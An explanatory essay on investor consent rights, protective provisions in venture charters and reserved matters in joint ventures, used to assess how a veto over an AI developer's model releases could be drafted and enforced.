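# Investor consent rights as a model for vetoes over AI model releases

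## What a consent right is and how it works

A consent right lets its holder block a named corporate action, such as a merger or the issue of a new class of shares, by withholding agreement. People in business often call it a veto. Investors in young companies usually ask for several consent rights, partners in joint ventures write them into their agreements, and governments have occasionally taken one for a public purpose. A company could in principle give someone the same right over the launch of an AI model.

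Suppose a startup's founders and employees own 80% of its shares, and two venture funds own the other 20%, for which they paid $10 million. The funds hold preferred stock, which has rights ahead of the founders' common shares, including the right to get their investment back first in a sale. A larger company offers $30 million for the whole business, and the startup's board of directors votes to accept. The funds would get back their $10 million with no profit, while the founders and employees would divide the remaining $20 million. The funds think the company could be worth far more in a few years, so they refuse. If they hold a consent right over a sale, their refusal blocks it, even though they own only a fifth of the company.

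### Who decides when nobody has a veto

Most venture-backed startups incorporate in Delaware, wherever they operate. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do. Those people are the officers (the chief executive and other senior managers), who run the company day to day. Shareholders elect the directors and can remove them by majority vote, but according to the law-school text Open Casebook, they do not run the business.

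A few large transactions, including mergers, need approval from the shareholders as well as the board. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 251. Merger or consolidation of domestic corporations*, the board first adopts a resolution approving the merger agreement. Holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must then vote for it. In the startup, the founders and employees hold 80% of the shares, so they can supply that majority even if the funds vote their 20% against the merger.

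*Why do VCs need protective provisions anyway* (2016), by the law firm Reed Smith, explains that venture investors usually buy less than a majority of a company and limit the risk of that position by securing control over certain key decisions in advance. In an example from the National Law Review (2024), the investors get 25% of a company and the founders keep 75%, but the investors put in their money only on the condition that a sale requires their consent. Delaware law allows this arrangement because the board has authority except where the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The charter, also called the certificate of incorporation, is the public founding document that binds the company and all its shareholders.

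### The seven parts

The startup's clause might read as follows:

> While at least 500,000 shares of preferred stock are outstanding, the company shall not effect a sale of the company without the written consent of holders of a majority of the preferred stock. Any sale without that consent is void. The same majority may waive this provision for all holders.

This wording is simplified from NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, the model charter of the National Venture Capital Association, a trade body for American venture investors. *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025), a note by the law firm Foley & Lardner, calls the association's model documents the industry benchmark for venture financings in the United States. The wording follows the charter's September 2023 edition. The October 2025 changes discussed in the note concern the share purchase and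 investors' rights agreements.

Any consent right has seven parts: a holder, a document, a named action, a trigger, a voting threshold, a waiver and a remedy.

In the startup, the preferred stockholders hold the right as a class. The clause does not name either fund, so a fund that sells its shares passes its part in the right to the buyer. A contract could instead name a particular person or organisation as the holder. The startup's right lapses without a vote if conversions into common stock leave fewer than 500,000 preferred shares.

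The clause here is in the charter, which makes it a protective provision, the usual name for a consent right attached to a class of shares in a charter. The funds could instead have used a stockholder agreement, a separate contract between a company and some of its shareholders. Joint-venture partners commonly do this and call the listed actions reserved matters. The choice affects what happens after a breach. The NVCA drafters note that if the right is in the charter, an investor can argue that the forbidden act is void or voidable, instead of relying only on breach of contract. A void act never had legal effect, while a voidable act stands unless someone challenges it in time.

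The named action, a sale of the company, needs a definition. NVCA's covers a merger after which the old shareholders no longer hold a majority, and also the sale or exclusive licence of "all or substantially all" of the assets. A buyer might still take the whole working business but leave behind one valuable asset, such as the patents, and the parties could then argue over whether it had bought substantially all of the assets. The drafters suggest writing "business or assets" to close this gap. Vaguer wording causes more trouble. Net Lawman's *Reserved matters in a shareholders agreement*, a British guide to such lists, warns that a right limited to "material" or "significant" matters may be hard to enforce, whereas anyone can check a limit in money.

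The trigger is the event that makes consent necessary. In the startup, it depends on the verb "effect", which means to carry out a listed act. The 2020 edition of the model charter also barred the company from consenting to a listed act, which raised the question of whether a board broke the charter by approving a deal before asking the investors. The 2023 edition dropped those words, and its drafters explain that prior board approval is not a violation. The startup's directors therefore did not breach the charter when they voted for the $30 million offer. The company breaches it only if it carries out the sale without the funds' consent.

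The voting threshold determines which investors within the class have a veto. Suppose the larger fund owns 60% of the preferred stock (12% of the company) and the smaller fund owns 40% (8% of the company). If the threshold is a simple majority, which Built In's *Founders’ Cheatsheet* describes as common, the larger fund can give or refuse consent by itself and the smaller fund can do neither. If the threshold is 75% of the preferred stock, each fund can block a sale alone. Lead investors sometimes ask that the required vote include their own, whatever the size of their holding. Lawyers call the investors whose votes are enough to give consent the "requisite holders".

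A waiver gives up the right, either once or permanently. Under NVCA's wording, the holders who could vote to amend a term of the preferred stock can also waive it for the whole class. The larger fund can therefore waive the smaller fund's protection even if the smaller fund objects. A safety-minded holder is a party given a consent right to prevent harm to others, not to protect its own investment. If it held ordinary preferred stock alongside financial investors who did not share its reasons for wanting a veto, it would be in the smaller fund's position. It would need its own class of stock or a clause that requires its own vote.

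The remedy is what a court does if the company sells, or tries to sell, without the funds' consent. The court might forbid the sale, undo it, or leave it in place and award the funds money. The startup's clause makes an unapproved sale void. NVCA offers similar wording as an option, because a Delaware judge once declined to undo a transaction that breached an investor's consent right and left the investor to claim damages.

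### Notice, consultation, delay and seats on the board

Several other rights superficially resemble a consent right, and a company under pressure to share power may offer one of them instead.

Under a right to notice, the company must tell the holder what it is about to do. Delaware's merger statute, for example, requires a company to notify every shareholder, including holders of non-voting stock, at least 20 days before the meeting, and to include the merger agreement or a summary of it. With only this right, the two funds would learn of the sale in time to object or call a lawyer, but the founders would still approve it.

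A consultation right requires the company to ask for the holder's view before it acts, but the company may then do as it likes. The right's value depends on whether the directors care what the holder thinks, or what others would think of them for ignoring that view.

A right of delay lets the holder postpone the action for a fixed time. This can help the funds because the $30 million offer might expire in the meantime, and they could use the weeks to look for a better buyer. But if the original buyer is willing to wait, the sale goes through when the delay ends.

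The right to elect directors is a different kind of right from a consent right. A Delaware charter may give a class of stock the right to elect one or more directors, as NVCA's does, and only that class can remove them without cause. A director hears about plans early and votes on everything the board decides, which is far more than a consent right covers. But if the funds elect only one director on a board of five, the other four can outvote that director.

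A consent right also differs from a director's vote in whom the voter must serve. Every director, even one chosen by a single investor, owes fiduciary duties (legal duties of loyalty and care) to the company and all its shareholders. Shareholders can generally use consent rights in their own economic interest without regard to such duties, according to the NVCA drafters. *Joint Ventures*, a guide by the British law firm Foot Anstey, makes the same distinction. So the funds' director might feel bound to vote for the $30 million sale because it is a good deal for the shareholders as a whole, while the funds could still refuse it. Some charters combine the two by requiring board approval that includes the investors' director, which the NVCA drafters describe as a frequent compromise. That director still owes fiduciary duties when voting.

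### A power to stop, with no power to order

If instead the funds want to sell for $30 million and the founders do not, the consent right does not help the funds, because it lets them refuse a sale but not make the board agree to one. For investors who may want to press for a sale, the NVCA model documents point to another tool, the right to make the company buy back their shares. If the company owes that payment, the board can cite the debt as a reason to sell.

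Accountants draw much the same distinction when they decide who controls a company. The Australian Accounting Standards Board's *Appendix B* treats rights as protective if they relate to fundamental changes in a company's activities or apply in exceptional circumstances. An investor with only protective rights does not have power over the company. Under the same guidance, a right is real only if the holder has the practical ability to exercise it. The holder may lack that ability if it cannot get the necessary information or if the conditions leave too little time to act.

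A holder can still use a refusal to bargain. The two funds might say that they will consent at $40 million. This gives them influence over the terms of a deal that the founders want, but none if the founders are content to carry on as they are. If neither side gives way, they are deadlocked, and joint-venture agreements often include special provisions for this.

The same limit would apply to a veto over AI model releases. The holder could block a release, or consent on condition that the developer run more tests or fix a fault. But the holder could not order those tests if no release was planned, or make the developer withdraw a model already in use.

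### From the investor's money to people outside the company

Investors created these rights to protect their money. The magazine Entrepreneur describes them as a guard against actions that would reduce the value of an investor's shares or its return. Venture Hacks' *Understand protective provisions*, a guide for founders, says that the provisions protect preferred shareholders from unfair treatment by the majority, who hold common shares, and that investors should not use them to serve their other interests. A veto over model releases would exist to serve another interest, that of people outside the company whom a model might harm. This raises the question of whether a party concerned with safety could hold such a right and make it work.

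An AI developer releases a model when it makes the trained model available to people outside the company. It can do this through an app, through a paid connection to other firms' software, or by publishing the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) for anyone to download. The developer may release a model in stages, starting with a few selected customers. It cannot recall published weights once others have copied them.

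A charter can require consent for a model launch as easily as for a merger, and a class of stock can have a single holder. The holder's motive is harder to reproduce. AASB treats whether the holder would benefit from using a right as one sign that the right is real. A fund that blocks a sale at a low price hopes for a better price later. A holder that blocks a launch for safety reasons may gain nothing, and if it also owns shares, it may lose money by refusing. Damages would also be a poor remedy, because they would go to the holder while the harm would fall on others.

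A release veto would also cover a different kind of decision from most consent rights. Shareholders vote on mergers by default, but the board and officers normally decide on product launches alone, and a release veto would end that sole authority. Reserved matters are usually exceptional and do not call for quick decisions, according to Net Lawman, whereas model releases recur and developers race each other to make them. AASB lists selling products and developing new ones among the activities whose direction can amount to control of a company. A right to block decisions about them, if it is more than protective, may prevent anyone else from having that control. Founders therefore have more reason to resist a veto over launches, which come up every few months, than one over a merger, which may come up once in the company's life.

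## How the standard venture charter lists the actions investors can block

NVCA's model charter lists ten acts that a company may not carry out without its preferred stockholders' consent. Lawyers in a venture financing usually start from this list and add, delete or narrow items. The drafters explain in the footnotes why they chose particular words and what went wrong with earlier ones.

The drafters belong to NVCA's General Counsel Advisory Board, which meets about once a year to revise the forms, according to NVCA's *Model Legal Documents*. Of the twelve board members NVCA (2024) named, seven came from law firms and five from venture funds. According to Morgan Lewis' *What's New in the NVCA Model Legal Documents* (2024), most of the then-recent changes came in 2023, with more in January, April and July 2024. NVCA revised the charter again on 30 October 2024 and, as NVCA (2025) announced,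 on 2 October 2025, so the current edition dates from October 2025 at the earliest. On 16 November 2026, NVCA (2026) announced updates to seven of its model documents. The wording quoted here dates from September 2023, so a lawyer should check it against the current file before copying any of it.

### The opening words

Suppose the two funds in the startup hold 1,000,000 preferred shares, for which they paid $10 each. The larger fund has 600,000 and the smaller fund 400,000. The list in their charter opens with a sentence that applies to every item. In simplified form it reads:

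> While at least 500,000 shares of preferred stock are outstanding, the company shall not, directly or indirectly, by amendment, merger, conversion or otherwise, take any of these actions without the written consent or affirmative vote of the requisite holders, in addition to any other vote the law requires. Any action taken without that consent is void from the start.

NVCA's wording adjusts the minimum of 500,000 shares if the company splits or combines its stock. Without the adjustment, the company could end the funds' consent right by combining every four preferred shares into one, which would reduce 1,000,000 shares to 250,000 even though neither fund had sold any.

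The words "directly or indirectly" and the methods listed after them stop the company from reaching a forbidden result by a different legal route. The drafters name mergers because companies had used them to remove preferred stock's terms without the preferred stockholders' vote. The newer editions also name conversion, domestication, transfer and continuance. A conversion turns a corporation into another kind of entity, such as a limited liability company. The other three move a company from one jurisdiction's law to another's. According to Baker Donelson's *NVCA Revises Model Forms Post-Moelis Ruling*, NVCA added them because they can affect preferred stockholders in the same way as a merger. The firm dates the additions to January 2024, but the September 2023 edition already contains them.

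The startup could, for example, convert into a limited liability company and adopt a new operating agreement that leaves out the funds' veto. A clause that named only sales and mergers might not apply, because a conversion is neither. The words "or otherwise" cover methods the drafters did not think of.

The phrase about other votes means that a merger needs the funds' consent in addition to the approvals it already requires.

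The last sentence of the clause makes a forbidden act void from the start. When parties have agreed to such wording, Delaware judges have declined to weigh the hardship that undoing the act would cause. Voiding works well for acts that exist only in law. A court can treat new shares as if the company had never issued them, but it cannot recall a model's published weights.

The drafters deliberately left out the "no impairment" clause, a broader protection that forbids a company from doing anything that would circumvent its charter. They consider such clauses dangerous because disgruntled minority investors can sue under them when no specific provision supports their claim, so they prefer to name each forbidden act. By the same reasoning, a promise not to release "unsafe" models would invite argument over every launch, and a safety-minded holder would do better with a list of defined releases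 it can block.

### What the list covers

The table groups the ten acts in NVCA's list. Many of the limits and exceptions appear in square brackets, which means the parties must choose whether to keep them.

| Act that needs consent | Risk to the investors | Limits and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Sale, merger or liquidation | The majority could sell early or cheaply | The parties can exempt true sales and block only other mergers and conversions |
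| Change to the charter or bylaws | The majority could delete the investors' rights | The item can cover only changes that harm the preferred stock |
| New shares, or a higher number of authorised shares | New investors could rank ahead of the old ones | Shares that rank below the preferred stock can be exempt |
| Dividends and share buybacks | Cash leaves the company before the investors recover their money | The company may buy back departing employees' shares at no more than the original price |
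| New or larger employee share plans | Each investor's percentage shrinks | Board approval that includes the investors' directors can be enough |
| Debt | Lenders rank ahead of all shareholders | The company may borrow up to a fixed total; leases, bank credit lines and ordinary trade debts can be exempt |
| Subsidiaries with outside owners, or the sale of a subsidiary's shares or main assets | The company could move its business out of the investors' reach | Wholly owned subsidiaries are exempt from the ban on creating new ones |
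| Board size or directors' voting power | The majority could outnumber the investors' directors | The whole item is optional |
| Digital tokens | The company could raise money without issuing shares | Board approval that includes the investors' directors can be enough |

Most of these items protect the investors' money or their place in the order of payment. Suppose the startup sells $20 million of a new series of preferred stock, whose buyers have the right to get their money back before anyone else. If the startup is later sold for $25 million, the new investors take $20 million and the two funds share the remaining $5 million, half of what they paid.

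A veto over harmful changes to the charter would probably not have protected the funds. The drafters explain that Delaware law generally does not treat creating a senior series as a change that adversely affects the older preferred stock, so they list new shares as a separate item. They also leave out "blank check preferred", a power that would let the board create new series without further stockholder approval.

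An optional phrase in the item on new shares also lets investors block promises to issue them. Startups often raise money through convertible notes (loans that turn into shares) or SAFEs (agreements under which an investor pays now and receives shares in a later financing). Without the phrase, a startup could sign a SAFE first and ask for consent only when it had to issue the shares. A refusal would then make the startup break its promise to the new investor. An AI developer could put the same pressure on a veto holder by promising a model to a large customer before asking for consent to launch it.

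The debt item shows how to write a limit that a company cannot avoid by taking small steps. Suppose the limit is $1 million and the company already owes $700,000. A new loan of $400,000 needs consent because the limit applies to total debt, including the new loan. If it applied to each loan, the company could borrow $900,000 as often as it liked without consent. A release clause needs a similar cumulative limit if a developer can turn one model into a much more capable one through a series of small updates.

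The charter also restricts sales in a way that does not depend on anyone's vote. The company has no power to carry out a merger that counts as a sale unless the merger agreement divides the price in the order the charter sets. A release clause could similarly forbid a launch until the developer had completed named tests. The veto holder would then not have to decide whether to refuse, although somebody would still have to judge whether the tests were adequate.

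### One class or several series

After several rounds of investment, a company has several series of preferred stock, usually called Series A, Series B and so on. The charter can let the holders of all series vote together as one class or require a separate vote of each series.

Suppose the two funds hold the startup's 1,000,000 Series A shares, with 600,000 belonging to the larger fund, and a third fund then buys 1,100,000 Series B shares. If all the preferred stock votes together and each share has one vote, a majority is anything over 1,050,000 votes. The third fund can now give consent by itself, so the larger Series A fund has lost its veto. If the charter also requires a majority of Series A, the larger Series A fund keeps its veto. Each series vote adds a party that can block the listed acts.

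Votes do not always match the number of shares. Each preferred share in the NVCA charter has as many votes as the number of common shares into which its owner could convert it:

votes per preferred share = original issue price ÷ conversion price

The two prices are equal at first, so each share has one vote. To compensate earlier investors, many charters lower the conversion price if the company later sells shares for less. Baker Donelson notes that under the newer wording on sales of the company, these adjustments count when the preferred stockholders vote as a single class.

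Suppose the third fund paid less than $10 a share, and this cut the Series A conversion price from $10 to $8. Each Series A share now has 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 votes, so the series has 1,250,000 of the 2,350,000 total votes. The third fund's 1,100,000 votes are no longer enough for a majority, which takes more than 1,175,000, but the two original funds can give consent together. If a release veto depended on this vote, the price of the latest shares could shift the veto from one investor to another. A safety-minded holder would avoid that by holding a separate series with its own vote.

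### Approval by the investors' directors

For some actions, the charter lets the company get the approval of the "Requisite Directors" instead of the stockholders' consent. This approval is a board vote, and the parties can require that it include the votes of one or more directors elected by the preferred stockholders. If the company can't get this approval, it can still ask the stockholders for their consent.

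A second list is in a separate contract, the investors' rights agreement. Under NVCA's model, the acts on that list need consent from some of the directors the investors chose. Baker Donelson describe how the agreement also covers an "Approved Annual Budget", which has passed a vote including the required investor directors, and an accompanying cash management policy. The charter's drafters suggest that investors consider moving some or all of this second list into the charter, where a breach might make the act void.

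Directors have fiduciary duties when they approve an action because the board manages property that belongs to the company. A stockholder giving consent generally has no such duties, since the vote comes with the stockholder's own shares. The drafters cite a Delaware decision, *In re Synthes*, to support this freedom from fiduciary duties.

This difference matters to anyone who prefers a safety-minded director to a veto. Such a director could approve a launch at an ordinary board meeting, which suits a decision that comes up every few months. But in an ordinary company, the director could not block a launch solely to protect outsiders. They would need to connect the danger to the company's interests, for example through lawsuits or lost customers.

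When an investor sells shares, the buyer acquires the seller's part in the class's consent right but, according to Morgan Lewis, does not by default acquire the right to choose a director under the current voting agreement. The default for the director's seat is better for a safety-minded holder, because a later owner of the shares might have no interest in safety.

### Tokens, a technology on the list

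The list's closest parallel to a model release is the optional item on digital tokens. A note on JD Supra, which republishes law firms' articles, lists a protective provision on cryptocurrency among the changes in NVCA's first update since 2014. A company can raise money by selling tokens, which buyers can hold or trade on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. This doesn't require issuing shares or borrowing, so the items on stock and debt might not apply.

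The NVCA charter's item on tokens is broad. Without approval, the company may not "sell, issue, sponsor, create or distribute" tokens or let a subsidiary do so. The definition covers digital tokens, cryptocurrency and "other blockchain-based assets", so a company could not avoid the item by renaming the product. The item also covers public sales, advance sales and any instrument that its owner can later exchange for tokens.

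The drafters saw that a charter binds only the company, so a founder or manager could still launch a token personally. Investors who worry about this can ask managers to make the same promise in the voting agreement or in their employment contracts.

A release clause could follow this pattern closely. It would need to name several actions, because a developer can sell access to a model, license it to another firm or publish its weights. It would also need to cover subsidiaries and include a definition that still worked after the technology changed. Separate promises might be needed from employees who could copy the weights.

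The token item is weaker evidence that investors would accept a veto over launches. A startup that issues tokens is usually raising money, much as it does when it sells shares, so investors had a financial reason to add the item. Most startups never issue tokens, so most founders gave up little by agreeing to it. A model launch, by contrast, is part of an AI developer's ordinary business. Even for tokens, the standard charter allows approval by a board vote that includes the investors' director, so the preferred stockholders have no veto of their own if that director agrees.

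### How a company gets consent

The parties settle the list before the investors pay. According to Built In, the standard term sheet, a summary of the deal's main terms, sets out the protective provisions under the heading "Charter". The company then files the new charter with the state of Delaware immediately before the first closing, when the investors' money arrives. After that, the founders cannot delete an item without the investors' consent, because changing the charter is also on the list.

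Suppose the startup later wants to borrow $2 million, above its limit of $1 million. The board can approve the loan first. The company then sends the preferred stockholders a written consent, a short document that describes the loan and records their approval. If the charter requires a simple majority, the larger fund's signature is enough. A partner or another authorized person signs for the fund. The fund's director may have voted for the loan at the board meeting, but that vote does not count as the fund's consent because the director cast it as a member of the board.

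Delaware law allows stockholders to act by written consent without a meeting unless the charter forbids it, and the company must promptly notify those who did not sign. The smaller fund may therefore learn about the loan only after the larger fund has approved it. Because the charter requires prior consent, the company must have the larger fund's signature before it takes the loan.

A company often asks investors to consent to several actions in one document. A new financing, for example, usually means issuing new shares, raising the number of authorised shares, revising the charter and perhaps enlarging the board. The company may also ask the investors to waive other rights that would block the financing.

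A waiver can cover more than one transaction. The larger fund could allow the startup to borrow up to $3 million at any time in the next year without seeking consent for each loan. The waiver would bind the smaller fund too. If a group of investors held a release veto on the same terms, a majority could waive it for every model the developer launched that year.

Holders also need information to decide whether to consent. In NVCA's forms, the investors' rights agreement gives larger investors financial statements and budgets. Baker Donelson report that the newer version also requires the company to upload information that a major investor reasonably requests. These documents would help a fund judge a loan, but a safety-minded holder would learn very little from them about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A release clause would therefore need its own right to see test results.

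### How the right ends

The protective provisions usually end when the company goes public, because they apply only while a minimum number of preferred shares is outstanding. An initial public offering (IPO) that meets the charter's conditions converts all the preferred stock into common stock. Morgan Lewis notes that the model charter now offers the same treatment for a direct listing, in which existing shares begin trading on an exchange without a traditional offering.

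An investor can also lose the right earlier. NVCA's charter includes a sample "pay-to-play" provision that converts some or all of an investor's preferred stock into common stock if the investor does not put enough money into later rounds. The October 2025 documents contain a similar option for financings paid in stages. According to Foley & Lardner, an investor that misses a later instalment can lose its preferred stock and the protective rights that came with it.

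These rules make sense for venture investors, who expect to sell their shares after an IPO and whom the company relies on for further money, but they would suit a release veto badly. A charity that held preferred stock in an AI developer could lose its veto simply because it couldn't afford to invest in the next round. Even if it kept investing, the veto would disappear at the IPO, when the company might be about to release its most capable models. A release veto would have to belong to a class of stock that did not convert in either case.

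### Vetoes over products and budgets

Tokens are the only item on the charter's list that concerns what the company makes or when it sells its products. VC Beast, a website about venture capital, tells founders that vetoes over new shares, debt and a sale of the company are normal. It advises them to watch for unusual additions, such as investor approval for hiring key executives or changing the business model.

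The founders' objection is partly about speed and partly about who runs the company. Managers decide on products and spending all the time, often knowing things an outside investor doesn't. If the startup needed the larger fund's approval for each product, a holder of 12% of the shares could direct the business by refusing, while the founders remained responsible for the results.

An investor could reply that it paid for a share in a particular business. If a medical software company switches to making video games, the investor may lose its money, just as it might if the company were sold at a low price, and it cannot block the change with a minority of the votes.

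NVCA's forms give investors some control over the annual plan and leave most individual decisions to the managers. Morgan Lewis reports that the company must now send investors a board-approved annual budget, which was previously optional. If the agreement also requires an investor director's approval, that director can object to the plan once a year but does not review each purchase. According to Baker Donelson, NVCA has removed from the stock purchase agreement the company's promise to spend the investors' money on product development and other general purposes.

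Approval rights create a further problem when investors pay in stages. In an example from Foley & Lardner, an investor pays $5 million at once and owes another $5 million when the company reaches a milestone, such as the launch of a "version 2.0" product. The law firm asks what should happen if the investor's own approval rights prevent the company from reaching the milestone. An investor who could veto the launch could avoid the second payment by refusing consent. If such an investor could also veto the release of an AI model, the developer would have reason to doubt any refusal the investor attributed to safety.

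## Shared vetoes in joint ventures and co-development agreements

Companies that run a business together often give each other vetoes over decisions that venture investors leave to managers, including what the business makes and how it spends its money. A partner in a joint venture usually contributes more than cash, such as technology, a factory or customers, so a bad product decision can hurt its own business as well as its investment.

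Baker & McKenzie's *International Joint Ventures Handbook* (2015) covers equity joint ventures, in which the partners own shares in a separate company. In a contractual joint venture, the partners cooperate without forming a company, and committees created by the contract make any joint decisions.

Suppose a carmaker and a battery maker each own half of a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The battery maker licenses its designs to the company, and the carmaker buys most of the batteries.

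### Managers, board and owners

Foot Anstey describes up to three tiers of control in a joint venture. Managers carry out the business plan, the board supervises them and usually decides by simple majority, and the owners keep the most fundamental or sensitive decisions for themselves. At the battery company, the managers might order lithium, the board might approve next year's production schedule, and the two owners might decide whether to build a second factory.

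When a decision goes to the owners, each partner can consider it at its own headquarters instead of leaving it to directors who owe duties to the battery company.

According to *Back to Basics* (2024), a briefing on property joint ventures by the law firm CMS, equal partners commonly appoint half the board each. If the carmaker and the battery maker appoint three directors each, a majority takes four votes, so either side can already block an ordinary board decision. A partner with 30% of the shares and two of the six directors can block only the reserved matters.

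CMS notes that partners may exempt ordinary business and anything already approved in the business plan from the veto. This exemption would be risky for a release veto. If a developer's annual plan listed four model launches and the veto holder approved the plan in January, the holder might have consented to all four before anyone had tested the models.

### What joint-venture partners add to the list

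Many of the vetoes in a joint venture resemble those in the venture charter. *Joint Ventures 2025* (Matsushita, Sato and colleagues, 2025) lists dealings with related parties among the typical reserved matters in Japan, alongside the familiar vetoes over new shares, mergers, changes to the company's articles and liquidation. The partners can write these vetoes into the articles or attach them to a class of shares. On less important matters, the minority partner often has only a right to be consulted.

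Other lists cover more of how the business is run. Ankura's *Who's in Charge?* (2020), a study by a joint-venture consultancy, gives plans and budgets, acquisitions, large investments and contracts with the partners as commonly listed decisions. Foot Anstey add large contracts, lawsuits and a change in the venture's business. Lists can also cover technology. In a drug collaboration described in BioNTech's *Form 6-K* (2025), a joint committee must approve licences of other companies' inventions and sublicences of the product. The table applies these items to the battery company.

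| Reserved matter | What one partner could block |
|---|---|
| Business plan | A move from car batteries into home energy storage |
| Annual budget | A large increase in research spending |
| Major investments | A second factory |
| Large contracts | A ten-year commitment to buy lithium |
| Contracts with a partner | Sales to the carmaker below the market price |
| Technology | A licence that lets a rival use the battery design |

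Ankura examined how 30 agreements for 50:50 joint ventures handled 38 decisions. Almost all of them required both partners to agree on a broad range of decisions. Every agreement required both partners to approve amendments, and 87% expressly required both to approve a new partner. The other 13% had the same effect, because admitting a partner meant amending the agreement.

Ankura also found that equal partners had vetoes over budgets, business plans and important company policies more often than partners that owned 40–49%. Moving from 49% to 50% ownership typically brought a large increase in voting power. However, votes do not have to match ownership. MillerCoors, an American beer venture, divided its economic rights 58:42 and its votes 50:50. A safety-minded holder could likewise have a full veto with a small shareholding, or with no share of the profits, if the other owners agreed.

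Ankura's sample of thirty agreements is small, and Ankura do not explain how they chose it. A single agreement can move a result by over three percentage points. The findings are good evidence that partners can agree to share control of budgets and plans, but weaker evidence of how often joint ventures in general do so.

A long list can still leave gaps. According to Ankura, 61% of the agreements did not specify who decides unlisted matters. The consultancy recommends a general clause that leaves unlisted day-to-day decisions to managers. An AI developer with such a clause could treat a launch as day-to-day business unless the list included it.

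CMS reports that agreements may suspend the voting rights of a partner that fails to provide promised funding, and that they need to cover conflicts of interest in which a partner cannot vote. A safety-minded holder would need an exemption from any funding condition, for the same reason it would need one from a venture charter's pay-to-play provision.

### From a refusal to a deadlock

Suppose the carmaker wants to build a second battery factory for $400 million and the battery maker refuses. Foot Anstey advises partners to settle in advance whether a failed vote leaves things as they are or counts as a deadlock. If it leaves things as they are, the factory isn't built, whereas a deadlock starts a procedure that may end with someone else making the decision.

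The procedure usually begins with more talks. CMS describe a separate meeting where the partners exchange information to support their positions, and then a set period for negotiation. If they still disagree, the dispute goes to senior executives of the two parent companies, who may see the factory as one part of a wider relationship. The carmaker's chief executive might, for example, offer to buy more batteries from the battery maker's other plants. Ankura found some form of internal escalation in 80% of the agreements.

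An outsider may then help. Seventeen percent of the agreements provided for non-binding mediation, in which a mediator can suggest compromises but cannot impose one. CMS also mention experts, whose suitability depends on the project. For example, an engineer could report on whether the factory's design was sound, but this would not settle whether the battery maker should invest $200 million in it.

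Binding arbitration, which Ankura found in 57% of the agreements, takes the final decision away from both partners. One agreement used "baseball" arbitration, in which the arbitrator must choose one side's proposal without changing it. This encourages both sides to make reasonable proposals. Baseball arbitration would suit a price dispute better than a release decision, where the arbitrator might have to choose between launching a model now and never launching it.

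Some agreements give one partner a casting vote, which breaks a tie. The partners may limit it to subjects on which one of them has special expertise or more to lose. In a Middle Eastern chemical venture described by Ankura, the chair of the board has a casting vote on capital projects worth $1 million to $3 million and on certain changes to the operating budget. The partners take turns appointing the chair each year. In a dispute over a model release, this arrangement would let the developer wait until its turn to appoint the chair and then launch.

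A 50:50 aerospace and defence venture used a narrower tie-break. The partners disagreed about which business opportunities belonged to the venture, so they added an independent director who alone decided that question and had no other vote. An AI developer and a veto holder could similarly appoint an expert to decide only whether a model fell within the consent clause. The holder would still decide whether to allow the model's release.

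Under a sole-risk provision, the partner that wants a project can pursue it alone, at its own expense and risk. The carmaker, for example, could build the factory without the battery maker's money. Ankura report such provisions in only 12% of 50:50 ventures. A sole-risk provision protects a partner whose objection is financial, because that partner no longer bears the cost of a bad investment. It would be useless to a veto holder concerned about safety, since a model that the developer released alone could still harm people outside the company.

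Finally, one partner may buy out the other, or they may end the venture and sell its assets. Only 27% of Ankura's 50:50 agreements allowed for exit after a lasting deadlock. In a "shoot-out", a common form of buy-out, the carmaker might name a price of $300 million for half the company. The battery maker must then either sell its half or buy the carmaker's half at that price. The carmaker has a reason to name a fair price because it does not know whether it will buy or sell.

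That reasoning fails if the carmaker knows that the battery maker cannot raise $300 million. The carmaker can then name a low price and expect to buy. A charity with a release veto would be in a similar position against a large AI developer, and it would lose its veto along with its shares. A release clause should therefore not count a refusal on safety grounds as a deadlock that allows a buy-out.

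### What happens while the partners argue

If talks fail, CMS expects things will probably continue as they were before the dispute. Partners can write this default into the agreement. Ankura found that 30% of the agreements carried the old budget over when the partners could not approve a new one, sometimes with an increase for inflation. If the battery company's last budget was $200 million and the agreement adds 3%, the managers can spend $206 million while the dispute continues. That lets them pay wages and buy materials, but not start a $400 million factory.

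This default favours the battery maker, which wants no change. It only has to keep refusing, while the carmaker has to persuade it, offer something in return or go without the factory. Delay may also make the project less valuable, for example if a rival builds a factory first.

The advantage moves to the other side when an existing arrangement is about to expire. If the carmaker's supply contract ends in June and its renewal is a reserved matter, the battery maker can stop a running business by refusing consent. Partners need to work out what each of them can refuse and what happens if nobody signs.

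During a dispute over a new model, the model stays unreleased by default, which favours a safety-minded veto holder. However, models already in use stay in use, and if the previous budget carries over, the developer could keep training the next model throughout the dispute.

### A committee that approves drug launches

BioNTech's filing describes a drug collaboration in which the partners share a decision about a product launch. In 2025, the German company BioNTech and the American company Bristol Myers Squibb agreed to develop and sell BNT327, an experimental antibody for solid tumours. They share profits and losses equally. Bristol Myers Squibb pays $1.5 billion upfront, $2 billion in anniversary payments through 2028, and up to $7.6 billion more for reaching development, regulatory and commercial milestones.

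A joint steering committee oversees the project. Each company has one vote on it, however many representatives attend. The decision to launch the drug has three main steps, which the companies repeat for each country and each medical use:

1. A joint commercialization committee recommends whether to launch. If its members do not agree unanimously, they pass the matter to the steering committee.
2. The steering committee decides. The companies may not launch the drug without its approval.
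3. If the steering committee does not approve, two lower committees consider changes to the regulatory, commercial and pricing strategies and bring them back for another decision.

The steering committee must also approve the earlier application to a drug regulator. Both requirements are subject to a clause in the agreement's section on independent development, which covers work that one company does alone.

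The approval rule covers a first launch and also a "label extension", which might allow the companies to sell the drug for another type of cancer. An AI developer can likewise add a new capability to a model that customers already use, and a release clause that covered only the first launch would not apply to that change.

If the steering committee cannot agree, the dispute goes to named representatives of each company, who must confer in good faith. If they also fail to agree, the contract gives Bristol Myers Squibb the final say on some matters and BioNTech the final say on others. The remaining matters need mutual agreement. Without it, neither company may take a new action on the matter, and anything they agreed earlier continues unchanged. They cannot take the matter to the contract's ordinary dispute-resolution process.

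BioNTech redacted the lists showing which matters each company has the final say on and which need mutual agreement. The public therefore cannot tell who, if anyone, breaks a tie over a launch, or whether the lists exempt safety questions from the tie-break. Each company has a veto if launches need mutual agreement, but if one company has the final say, the other has only a right to delay them. Similarly, if an AI developer published a release veto but redacted the tie-break, outsiders could not tell whether the veto holder could block a release or only delay it.

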